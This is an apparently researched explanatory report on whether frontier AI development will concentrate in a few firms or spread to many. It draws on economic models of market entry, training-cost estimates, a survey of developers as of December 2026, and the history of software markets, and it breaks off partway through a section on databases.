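# Will frontier AI development concentrate in a few firms or spread to many?

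## What is being counted, and who builds frontier models now

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and computer code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. As of December 2026, a handful of American companies build the strongest models, and a larger group of American and Chinese developers is some months behind. Economists, investors and regulators disagree about how the industry will develop. Some expect the cost of each new generation to reduce the field to two or three firms, perhaps one. Others expect copying and free publication to make capable models so widely available that no firm keeps an advantage for long.

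Part of that disagreement is only about definitions, because some people count the companies that can build the world's best model and others count the organisations that can use a good one.

### Training, inference and weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, the developer runs huge quantities of text through it, adjusts the weights a little each time so that its predictions improve, and then trains it further on tasks and on feedback about its answers. Engineers measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training is a sunk cost, because the developer pays for all of it before the model has any customers and cannot get the money back if the model disappoints.

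Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Each answer takes computation, so the cost of inference grows with use. Companies usually charge for it by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. OpenAI's strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

*Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings Institution working paper that Jai Vipra co-wrote, bases its case for a concentrated market on this division. Training is a high fixed cost and serving one more customer costs very little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. The claim about serving now looks weaker, because developers let a model use more computation on a hard question. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models,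 ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest and highest effort settings. The model's score on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations, rose from 35 to 58, and the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Customers therefore pay for a good part of a model's capability each time they use it.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. People often call such models open source, usually wrongly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none came with the account of its training data that the definition requires. An organisation that has the weights can run the model on its own machines, and the developer cannot take it back, but the weights alone are not enough to train the next model.

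### Leaders, followers and operators

People in this debate mix up the numbers of leaders, followers and operators. Leaders are the developers that set the highest level of capability. Followers reach the same level later, and the delay is called the capability lag. Operators are organisations that can run a capable model on hardware they control, whoever built it.

An invented example shows how these counts can move in opposite directions. Suppose that in one year five firms train models at the frontier and four more are a few months behind. The best downloadable model needs eight servers, and 50 other organisations can spare that many. The next year, the price of a competitive training run triples. Two of the five leaders cannot raise the money, so they train cheaper models and fall half a year behind. Meanwhile, one of the followers publishes the weights of a model that matches the previous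 year's best and runs on a single server, which 2,000 organisations have.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 5 | 3 |
| Followers | 4 | 6 |
| Operators | 50 | 2,000 |

In this world, the field is consolidating and AI is also spreading, for separate reasons. The number of leaders depends on the cost of a new training run, while the number of operators depends on the cost of running a model that someone else has trained and given away.

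The number of operators also depends on what "capable" means. If it means matching a fixed standard, such as last year's best model, the number will tend to rise, since nobody can recall published weights and hardware improves. If the standard rises with the frontier, the number can fall, and it can also rise suddenly. On 27 October 2026 the best models with published weights scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 58 for the leader. Eight days later the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had scored 46. The frontier had not moved, but anyone with enough hardware could now run a much stronger model.

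Hardware limits who can run strong models. In September, using an earlier version of the index, Mozilla calculated that the best model that ran on one server scored ten points below the top, and the best that ran on a single graphics processor (GPU) scored 23 below. In the survey that Mozilla cites, 27 percent of 1,411 developers named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, and 23 percent named the complexity of deployment. Far more organisations are therefore free to download a strong model than can run it well.

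### Two measures of concentration

Concentration is how much of a market, or of the capacity to build frontier models, the largest few firms hold. Economists usually measure it in one of two ways. Take an invented market of six developers with 40, 25, 15, 10, 5 and 5 percent of revenue. The simpler measure adds up the shares of the top few, here 40 + 25 + 15 = 80 percent for the top three. The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of all the shares:

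1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 25 + 25 = 2,600

The index runs from near zero, for a market of very many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. At 2,600, this market is as concentrated as one with about 3.8 firms of equal size (10,000 divided by 2,600). Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Squaring the shares gives extra weight to a dominant firm, whose lead may not show in the top three's combined share. If one company had 70 percent and six rivals had 5 percent each, the top three would still hold 80 percent, but the Herfindahl index would be 5,050.

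Neither formula helps with the harder choice of which quantity to measure shares of. Suppose the two smallest firms in the first market charge a tenth of what the others charge. If shares are measured by requests answered instead of revenue, each of them has 26 percent, the firm with the most revenue has 21, and the index drops to about 2,090. Costs differ on that scale among the ten highest-scoring models in Artificial Analysis's October results, where the cheapest cost $0.96 per task and the most expensive $13.04. Shares of sales are also a poor guide to the capacity to build models, because a company with few customers may own enough chips to train the next leading model.

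### The developers as of December 2026

| Developer | Newest models (2026) | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | No |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, 17 November | No |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 28 October; Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November | No |
| Meta (US) | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, 12 October | Not so far |
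| Amazon (US) | Ergo, 1 December | Yes |
| Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling 2 Mini, 20 November | Yes |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights published 4 November | Yes |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1 Flash, in the October ranking | Yes |
| Z.AI (China) | GLM-5.3, in the October ranking | Yes |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 4, still in training on 8 November | Not released |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the clearest leaders. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on 3 December on an Artificial Analysis scale designed for comparisons over time (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with two kinds of access (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial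 work in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on a different Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, when it was released (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work.

Google's year shows how quickly the top group can change. Google ranked seventh among laboratories in the list Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 4 September, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok models), Moonshot and Z.AI. At the end of that month it showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners, after what Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, describes as a long gap at the top of its range. By 27 October Google ranked third. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between,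 so the two rankings are not exactly comparable, but the new model is the obvious reason for most of the climb. Google called Gemini 4 Carbon its strongest model (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026) and opened it to developers and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). It introduced Neon eight days later (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026), and Artificial Analysis found Neon slightly stronger than Carbon and about 17 percent cheaper per task.

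Meta's place among the leaders is disputed. Alexandr Wang, who heads its AI laboratory, told Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, that the Muse Wonder pair were "true frontier models". Two weeks later, Muse Wonder Full had the best result in Artificial Analysis's test of reasoning over long documents, but its overall score did not exceed Gemini 4 Argon's. Amazon joined the list only this month, with the strongest American open-weight model. Thinking Machines, a start-up, is well below the frontier, with Inkling 2 Mini scoring 20 on the index.

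Moonshot is the Chinese developer closest to the leaders, about three months behind by Raschka's measure. DeepSeek and Z.AI scored 32 in October, below Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest Anthropic model in that ranking. Alibaba's next model has no public test results yet. Blake (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* that the model will use only 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token, which lowers the cost of inference and so matters most to those who want to run it.

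The number of leaders in the October scores depends on the definition. Two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were within five points of the top. Google was within eight, which makes three, and Moonshot was within twelve, which makes at least four. If a leader is any company whose model came first in at least one of the nine evaluations, there were five. Anthropic came first in four, OpenAI in two, and Google, Meta and Moonshot in one each. Three is a fair working figure for December, though a slightly different definition would make it two or five.

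These counts cover only public models. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Argon's first users were a few chosen partners. A ranking of releases can therefore make a leader's advantage look smaller than it is.

### Four ways the market could settle

Maximilian Gahntz, a policy analyst who advises the Economic Democracy Fund and is a fellow at Mozilla, published four scenarios this month that help to sort the arguments. The scenarios in *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) differ in how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

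| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who builds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Many firms catch up, as makers of generic drugs do once a patent expires |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | A few very large firms sell much the same product, as oil companies do |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Low | Different firms lead in different fields |
| Big AI | No | High | Large technology companies, each generation costing more than the last |

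Few firms remain at the frontier in Brent Crude AI and Big AI, the two scenarios where capital needs are high. How interchangeable their models are affects how much these firms earn more than how many there are. Gahntz argues that only Big AI justifies the frontier labs' current valuations, because only there can they earn oligopoly profits. Brent Crude AI could have just as few developers, but the value goes to the owners of infrastructure. A forecast that three firms will remain is therefore compatible with those firms being very rich or struggling.

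In Specialized Frontiers, concentration depends on whether one counts developers across the whole industry or within a single field. Gahntz expects general-purpose models to become largely interchangeable, while private data and close ties to an industry give some developers a lasting advantage in particular fields. There might be dozens of successful developers overall but only one or two in medical imaging, for example. A Herfindahl index for the whole industry would then be low, even though a hospital would have almost no choice of imaging models. The sellers of chips and computing win in all four of Gahntz's futures, so even Generic AI could be concentrated among its suppliers.

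The evidence on whether today's models are interchangeable is mixed. According to *Up the Stack*, an essay on the business of AI companies, they are largely undifferentiated and customers can switch between them easily. Prices at the top are consistent with this, since Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days apart with identical list prices. Further down the ranking, the gap between models depends much more on how difficult the work is. When Artificial Analysis moved to harder and more private tests in October, the leader's margin over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Models that are near substitutes on ordinary tasks can therefore differ widely on hard ones, and the market may well include customers for both kinds of work.

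Meta's return to frontier development gives some idea of the capital required. The company spent heavily on researchers and trained the Muse Wonder models in Prometheus, a data centre of about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

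## Training costs and how many firms a market can support

Every developer that wants to lead faces a training cost like the one Meta paid for Muse Wonder. Economists have studied for decades how many firms can afford such a cost. They find that the number depends on how large the cost is relative to total customer spending in the market, and on whether the cost grows as that spending grows.

### The cost test for natural monopoly

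A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more firms could. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q, and split Q into any two parts, Q1 and Q2. The market is a natural monopoly if

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Railways are the standard example of a natural monopoly. A second line between two towns costs about as much to build as the first, but unless the first is full, it could carry the second line's passengers at little extra cost.

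A high fixed cost and a low cost per customer often lead to a natural monopoly, but not always. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a ping pong ball factory, which is expensive to build but makes each ball cheaply. While the factory has spare capacity, building a second one is wasteful. Once it is full, meeting more demand requires another factory, and a rival may be able to build it as cheaply as the first owner. The paper adds that airlines and power plants also looked like natural monopolies in theory but turned out not to be.

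The factory is a poor stand-in for a language model, because a developer can serve more people by adding chips, without training the model again. Suppose training costs F and each answer costs c. One developer supplies Q answers for F + cQ, while two developers with identical models spend 2F + cQ between them to supply the same number. One developer is therefore cheaper by F at any scale. So AI probably passes the cost test, at least where models are interchangeable and big developers pay no more per answer than small ones. Much ordinary software also passes, including kinds that several firms sell at a profit.

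If a market passes the test, a second developer duplicates a cost but doesn't necessarily go bankrupt. Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, a survey of economic models of market entry, uses a stricter condition: one firm can cover its fixed cost but two cannot. AI could easily meet the first condition but not the second, and much of the argument about AI monopoly concerns that possibility.

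A market with room for only one firm might still have low prices if outsiders could enter at any moment. Polo sets out this idea, the theory of contestable markets, and shows how much it depends on entrants being able to recover their investment when they leave. Suppose an entrant buys equipment that costs $10 billion and lasts five years, undercuts the incumbent for a year, and then leaves. If it can resell the equipment for its full remaining value, it has to recover only $2 billion from that year's sales. If it can resell nothing, it has to recover all $10 billion, so the incumbent can charge far more without attracting entrants. Chips can be resold, but money spent on training a second-best model is mostly lost. The threat of entry is therefore weak protection for AI customers, and the number of firms that actually enter matters more.

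### How many firms a fixed cost leaves room for

The simplest model of entry has two stages. Firms first decide whether to enter, and each entrant pays a fixed cost F that it cannot recover. The entrants then compete for customers, who spend a total of S whatever the price. *Changing Industry Structure* (Duvall and Ford, 2001) uses this model to study telephone and broadcasting markets. If n identical firms sell identical products, and each chooses how much to sell while taking its rivals' output as given, each firm's profit can be derived in four steps.

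1. Total spending is fixed, so if total output rises by 1 percent, the price falls by about 1 percent.
2. Each firm has 1/n of the market. If one firm raises its own output by 1 percent, total output rises by 1/n percent, and the price p falls by 1/n percent.
3. The firm gains its margin, p − c, on the extra units and loses p/n on every unit it was already selling, in the same proportion. It stops expanding when the two are equal: p − c = p/n.
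4. So 1/n of its revenue is margin. Its revenue is S/n, and it earns S/n × 1/n = S/n² before paying the fixed cost.

New firms keep entering as long as S/n² is larger than F. Entry stops near the point where they are equal:

n = √(S/F)

Take a market in which customers spend $100 billion.

| Fixed cost per firm | √(S/F) | Firms that can survive | What each earns before fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
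| $1 billion | 10 | 10 | $1 billion |
| $4 billion | 5 | 5 | $4 billion |
| $10 billion | 3.2 | 3 | $11.1 billion |
| $25 billion | 2 | 2 | $25 billion |

Raising the fixed cost from $1 billion to $10 billion reduces the number of firms the market can support from ten to three. With a fourth firm, each would earn only $6.25 billion before the fixed cost, so all four would lose money. The market becomes a natural monopoly in Polo's sense only when the fixed cost passes $25 billion, a quarter of total customer spending. The number of firms grows with the square root of the ratio of market size to fixed cost, so supporting ten firms takes a market 100 times the fixed cost, and supporting twenty takes one 400 times the fixed cost.

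The result also depends on how intensely firms compete after they enter. Duvall and Ford account for this with a factor φ, making the formula n = √(φS/F). When firms compete on quantity, φ = 1. Lower values mean fiercer price competition, and at φ = 0.25 the $100 billion market with a $1 billion fixed cost supports five firms instead of ten. At φ = 0, two firms with identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit, so neither recovers any of F. A potential second firm that foresees this stays out, leaving a monopoly.

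*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that in November 2024 many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of answering requests, which is close to the φ = 0 case. In the entry model, low prices like those in the AI price war are a reason to expect fewer firms later, unless customers see real differences between the products. People usually take low prices as a sign that a market is healthy and will stay crowded.

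AI may be closer to competition in quantities than those prices implied. Duvall and Ford note that when firms must commit to capacity before they set prices, price competition gives the same result as competition in quantities. AI developers must secure chips before they can sell answers. But the result fails when firms have spare capacity, so a glut of data centres would push the industry back towards the price war.

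### When firms choose how much to spend

The first model treats F as fixed by technology, like the price of the smallest efficient factory. But developers choose the size of a training run, and they choose bigger ones to get better models. Economists call this kind of cost an endogenous sunk cost, meaning one that firms choose to raise to offer higher quality. The classic study is *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton 2007, first published in 1991).

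In the simplest version of Sutton's model, a firm buys quality u at a cost of u^β. Raising quality by 1 percent raises the cost by about β percent, so a high β means quality is expensive to improve. Customers choose whatever gives them the most quality per dollar. The firms again compete in quantities, and each earns S multiplied by the square of its market share.

Suppose that n firms all offer the same quality and one considers a 1 percent improvement. The better product takes share from its rivals, and working through the shares shows that the firm's earnings rise by 1 percent of 2S(n − 1)²/n³. Its costs rise by 1 percent of βF. It keeps improving until the two are equal:

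2S(n − 1)²/n³ = βF

Entry, as before, stops when F = S/n². Put that in place of F, and S cancels from both sides. What remains is

n + 1/n − 2 = β/2

So the number of firms depends only on β, not on the size of the market. It is about 3.7 for β = 4 and about 6.9 for β = 10.

With β = 4 and a $100 billion market, three firms each spend $7.4 billion on quality and earn $11.1 billion before that expense. If a fourth entered, each would spend $7.0 billion and earn only $6.25 billion. If the market grew to $1 trillion, the number of firms in the first model, with a fixed cost of $10 billion, would rise from three to ten. In the model with quality spending, every dollar figure would instead be ten times larger. The three firms would spend $74 billion each, a fourth would still lose money, and customers would get better products from the same three suppliers.

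The book's version adds a set-up cost that every entrant pays whatever quality it chooses. Duvall and Ford explain that small markets then behave as in the first model, and growth brings in more firms. Past a certain size, spending on quality outweighs the set-up cost, and concentration may stop falling or even rise as the market grows. The formula above describes the outcome in a very large market.

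Sutton examined the theory against twenty food and drink markets in six countries, where advertising, like higher quality, makes customers willing to pay more. The economist Symeonidis later tested it on British manufacturing. In ordinary industries, larger markets were less concentrated, but this relationship broke down in industries that spend heavily on advertising or research. AI developers spend heavily on research, so this is the closest historical support for expecting a ceiling on the number of firms. It supports the general pattern but not the specific figure of 3.7.

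The ceiling on the number of firms also depends on whether customers care enough about quality to switch. Polo shows this with a small model by Richard Schmalensee, in which firms compete for market share by advertising and r measures how strongly customers respond. When r is above 1, the number of firms in a very large market settles at r/(r − 1), which is five for r = 1.25 and three for r = 1.5. When r is 1 or less, the number of firms keeps growing with the market.

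### If quality rises only slowly with computation

Better models need disproportionately more computation. Goldstein and Salib describe the relationship as a power law and say that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more training. Sutton's model also uses a power law for costs, so Goldstein and Salib's claim implies a value of β and hence a number of firms.

| Extra spending needed to double quality | β | Number of firms |
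|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 8.5 |

When quality rises slowly with spending, the market can support more firms, because each has less to gain from outspending a rival. But the effect is modest. Even if doubling quality took ten thousand times the money, the market in the model would support only eight firms.

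"Quality" is hard to define. In the economic model it means what customers will pay for, but a scaling law measures something else, such as how well the system predicts text. A small gain on that measure may let an AI model finish a day-long programming task it would otherwise fail, and a customer might pay several times as much for the improved model. In that case β, measured in what customers value, is much lower than the scaling law suggests, and the ceiling is closer to three. If most customers want summaries and emails that last year's model already writes well, extra computation adds almost nothing they would pay for, and the ceiling is high. Both kinds of customer exist, so a single β for the whole industry is a simplification.

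The model leaves out several other things that matter for AI. Its firms are identical and choose their quality once, simultaneously, so none can wait a few months and copy the leader at lower cost. Its customers all want the same thing, so there are no niches for cheaper or more specialised developers. Its firms must cover their costs from sales, whereas Google and Meta can pay for training with advertising revenue, and start-ups can run at a loss for years on investors' money.

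The model also assumes that firms pay for all quality in advance. Developers now pay for some of it when the product is used, as with the effort settings of Claude Opus 5.5. This spending rises with sales, so it belongs in c rather than F. If a firm could improve its product only by spending more on each answer, its entry cost would not grow with the market, and the ceiling on the number of firms would disappear. The case for a permanent handful of firms therefore weakens as more capability comes from inference.

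### What training has cost

OpenAI put the cost of training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at over $100 million. Korinek and Vipra use an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the computation for Google's Gemini Ultra, from the same year, cost $130 million. They also report a finding by Epoch's Ben Cottier that spending on computation for frontier systems had grown about 3.1-fold a year. A later Epoch note estimated that the cost was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By 2024, when Cottier and colleagues published *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimates for the largest training runs of the near future had reached $1 billion. Speculation about the cost of GPT-5, released in 2025, reached the same figure.

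Extrapolating from the Gemini Ultra estimate at those two rates gives $1.0 to $1.2 billion for 2025, which fits the speculation, and $2.9 to $3.8 billion for 2026. An unusual model could fall well outside these ranges. Korinek and Vipra suggest that the trend could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, but at these rates the largest run in 2030 would cost roughly $190 to $350 billion. They also point out that training costs cannot outgrow the economy forever, so their growth must eventually slow.

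Estimates like these usually cover only the final training run, leaving out the trial runs developers use to decide what to build and the salaries of the people who design them. The most famous low figure, just over $5 million for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 in late 2024, is therefore misleading as a price of entry. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this objection but reply that OpenAI's published figures also leave out research, and that anyone can now build a V3-level model for about $5 million because the research is done. That is a good answer for firms trying to match existing models, but a firm trying to build something nobody has built must also pay for failed experiments.

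The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its adjusted costs for the quarter were therefore about $21 billion, several times the extrapolated cost of the year's largest training run. That total includes answering customers' requests, research, training and staff, but it does not show how much went to each.

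### The argument over fixed costs

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), the legal scholar Tejas Narechania made the case for natural monopoly by arguing that the average cost of a query keeps falling as use grows. Narechania conceded that software's fixed costs are not very high compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid, so duplicating them wastes less. That was reasonable for software in 2022, but it is harder to defend for an industry whose training sites use as much electricity as a large reactor produces.

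*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) applied the same reasoning to large language models, but only to the most capable ones. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier. They were writing when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, they counted sixteen laboratories that had passed the original GPT-4, and they made a more careful claim. As the cost of a frontier model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer firms, but the market is growing too, and they could not say which would grow faster. They thought that laboratories had already noticed the pressure, and that it helped to explain why several start-ups gave up their independence in 2024. Microsoft, for instance, hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in a $650 million licensing deal.

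Goldstein and Salib answer that the fixed cost is small beside the market. They set a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 against the more than $13 billion that OpenAI expected to take in during 2025, and put the cost of serving its users at perhaps $5 billion. One billion up front plus five to run the service, for over ten in revenue, does not look like a cost that keeps rivals out. (They have further arguments, that imitation is cheap and that data from users no longer gives an advantage.)

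They also cite OpenAI's prices, which fell from $10 per million input tokens for its best model in January 2025 to $1.25 for a better one, GPT-5, in August. That evidence is now weaker, since GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8, more than six times as much as GPT-5 did. The increase may only reflect a more expensive model, but OpenAI's prices no longer show competition driving prices down at the frontier. Their evidence on entry is stronger. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the key invention behind today's language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway. Money was also enough for Elon Musk's xAI to enter the market, and Korinek and Vipra note that it reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

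A fixed cost can be small beside the market and still leave room for only a few firms. By the entry formula, a $13 billion market with a $1 billion fixed cost supports √13, or about 3.6, firms. The $13 billion is only OpenAI's share, and if the whole market was four times as large, the number doubles to about seven. Goldstein and Salib's figures therefore count against a monopoly but are easily consistent with an oligopoly. This does little damage to their argument, since they accept that roughly four firms dominate the frontier and think this may be close to the best number for innovation. They disagree with Narechania about policy. Narechania would have the government consider regulating AI developers somewhat like utilities, partly to avoid duplicate spending. Goldstein and Salib reply that rival developers are not duplicating each other's work. Nobody knows which research direction will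 succeed, so several expensive bets are worth their cost even if most of them fail.

The bigger weakness is what they count as the fixed cost. OpenAI's revenue in its latest quarter comes to $40 billion a year. If, for illustration, the whole market is four times that, or $160 billion, and the fixed cost is one training run of $3 to $4 billion, the formula gives six or seven firms. If instead half of OpenAI's costs, about $42 billion a year, go on research and training, and every leader has to match this, the formula gives 1.95, which is room for one firm. These results aren't forecasts, because the $160 billion and the half are both invented, but they show how much the number of firms depends on whether research is part of the cost of staying at the frontier.

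Goldstein and Salib reply that the laboratories' losses come mainly from investment in research and growth, rather than from earlier models failing to pay for themselves. On that view, this year's spending should be compared with the revenue it will bring in later, which may be far larger than this year's. A firm that expects its market to triple can sensibly spend more than its current sales would justify. But its competitors will be doing the same, and they cannot all win the market share they expect.

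Market growth helps smaller firms only if it outpaces the cost of competing. If technology sets the cost of training and research, that cost becomes smaller relative to the market as the market grows, and more developers can join. If developers raise their spending in step with the market, as in Sutton's model, the relative cost doesn't fall. The figures so far look more like the second case: OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in a year, and training costs have historically come close to tripling every year. One company's sales and an extrapolated cost trend are limited evidence, but they give no sign yet that the market is growing faster than the cost of competing.

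## How software markets settled: dominance, turnover and re-entry

A program costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so nearly all software meets the cost condition for natural monopoly. If rival programs are similar and compete on price, the entry models predict only one seller in each category. The personal computer industry provides about fifty years of history to test this prediction.

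In five of the best-known software markets, between one and four firms ended up with most of the business. But the three oldest markets (office software, databases and web browsers) opened up again after they had looked settled. Web search and cloud computing have not reopened yet.

### Office software: one leader at a time

*Broadening Appeal*, by Campbell-Kelly, Aspray and colleagues, describes several thousand firms that started writing software for the first personal computers between about 1975 and 1982. Most were two or three people with hardly any capital. After IBM-compatible machines became the standard in 1983, many of these firms failed and newcomers needed venture capital. Each main type of office program then had one leader at a time, and the leader changed as customers moved to a new platform (the type of computer and operating system most people used).

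| Platform | Leading spreadsheet | Leading word processor |
|---|---|---|
| Early microcomputers | VisiCalc, until 1983 | WordStar, until 1989 |
| IBM PC with the text-based DOS system | Lotus 1-2-3, 1983 to 1993 | WordPerfect, 1989 to 1993 |
| PC with Windows | Microsoft Excel, from 1993 | Microsoft Word, from 1993 |

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, lost its lead to Lotus 1-2-3, as Liebowitz and Margolis (1999) describe in their chapter *Major Markets*. Lotus released 1-2-3 in January 1983 at $495, about twice VisiCalc's price. Reviewers immediately thought 1-2-3 was better, and by October it was outselling VisiCalc. Lotus later bought VisiCalc and withdrew it from sale.

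Excel took much longer to displace 1-2-3. Microsoft released it for the PC in late 1987, but it ran only under Windows, which few people used yet and which made Excel slow. Most reviewers still called it the best spreadsheet. Low End Mac's *The Rise of the Microsoft Monopoly* gives Lotus nearly 70 percent of unit sales in 1988, with about 10 percent each for Excel and Borland's Quattro. *Ain't It "Suite"?* (Gandal, Markovich and Riordan, 2012) puts Lotus at 66 percent of spreadsheet revenue in 1991 and Microsoft at 19. Unit and revenue shares aren't directly comparable, but Lotus had evidently lost little after more than three years of competing with a better product. Microsoft released Windows 3.0, the first version to sell widely, in 1990, and Excel passed 1-2-3 in 1993.

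In word processing, WordPerfect and the companies that later merged with it had 48 percent of revenue in 1991, compared with Microsoft's 23 percent, but Word took the lead in 1993. In September 1990, a WordPerfect executive vice president had already admitted in the news report *Windows Tips Software Firms' Power Balance* that the company was losing growth because it had no Windows version to sell.

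Liebowitz and Margolis think the better product won. Over about ten years, 1-2-3 won only one comparison review against Excel and Quattro, and Lotus made a series of bad bets. It maintained several DOS versions at once, wrote a spreadsheet for IBM's failed OS/2 system, and released its most original program on an expensive computer that hardly anyone bought. Novell, which bought WordPerfect in 1994, instead blamed that program's decline on anticompetitive acts by Microsoft. *ODF vs. OOXML*, a history of the later fight over document formats, quotes Novell's 2004 complaint. A federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2013.

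Owning Windows helped Microsoft, but it doesn't fully explain the company's success. Excel also dominated on the Macintosh, where Apple owned the operating system. In personal finance software, Intuit's Quicken stayed ahead of Microsoft Money until at least 1997, although Microsoft had the same advantages there. The dates fit an account in which the better product won when the platform changed, since most of 1-2-3's customers stayed until they were changing operating systems anyway.

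Liebowitz and Margolis also explain why one new leader, rather than several, replaced the old one. Microsoft could copy Excel for every departing Lotus customer at no extra cost, so it never ran short or had to raise its price. As a result, few customers settled for Quattro, which reviewers mostly ranked second. An AI developer, by contrast, needs chips to answer each request. If it runs short, it has to turn customers away or charge them more, which leaves business for its rivals.

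No rival has replaced Excel or Word since 1993. One reason is that Microsoft began to sell its programs bundled in an office suite instead of separately. Gandal and colleagues simulated a market where Microsoft offers both a spreadsheet and a word processor, while Lotus offers only a spreadsheet and WordPerfect only a word processor. In the simulation, adding a Microsoft suite took market share from both rivals but left customers better off. In the actual market, vendors received about $50 for a typical spreadsheet by 1997, less than a fifth of what they had received in 1988.

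The only large change since then has been the partial shift to Google's word processor, which runs in a web browser. Computer Chronicles Revisited, a blog on the history of personal computing, now describes commercial word processing as a duopoly of Microsoft and Google. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) that Microsoft still has significant market power in office suites, because customers are unable or unwilling to leave. In October 2026 the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) recommended giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the regulator set rules for its conduct. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of the CMA's early questions is whether customers can freely choose AI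 tools other than Microsoft's Copilot.

### How long leaders lasted in nineteen markets

In *Does Quality Win?*, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) studied 19 markets for personal computer products and services between 1982 and 1999, most of which had two or three firms and one dominant brand. They used magazine reviews to score quality from 2 to 10 and compared the scores with market shares year by year. The leader changed at least once in 17 of the 19 markets, and the average leader lasted 3.8 years.

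They also found 34 cases in which one brand overtook another in market share. In 30 of them, the overtaking brand had better quality or had recently gained it. A statistical test of which came first found that quality predicted later share but share did not predict later quality, which is evidence that reviewers weren't just favouring popular products.

This is surprising in markets where people want to use the same program as their colleagues. Tellis and colleagues explain it with two kinds of buyer. Some compare products and choose the best, while others copy whatever most of their colleagues use. A few of the copiers happen to work mostly with people who compare, so they choose the best product too, and then their own colleagues copy them. The best product eventually wins, but more slowly than if everyone had compared.

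The 3.8-year average reign is much less reliable than the finding about quality. In nearly every market, the average reign in the study equals the number of years observed divided by the number of leaders. Spreadsheets had two leaders in fourteen years, which gives an average of seven years. Excel's reign is counted only up to 1998, when the data end, though it has now lasted more than thirty years. A market observed for five years with one change of leader will show an average of 2.5 years even if the second leader stays forever. The study is good evidence that early leaders were easy to overtake, but it gives little support for the same conclusion about later ones.

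### Databases

A relational database stores information in linked tables, and most large organisations keep their accounts, orders and customer records in one. Oracle began selling such a system in 1979, and many competitors followed. In *Ellisons Views Bankrupt*, an April 2003 column in the trade magazine *eWeek*, Taschek (2003) counted "only three or four legitimate database players". IBM had just bought Informix, one of the last large independents. According to the research firm Gartner, Oracle had about 47 percent of relational database revenue in 2006, IBM 21 and Microsoft 17, or 85 percent between them.

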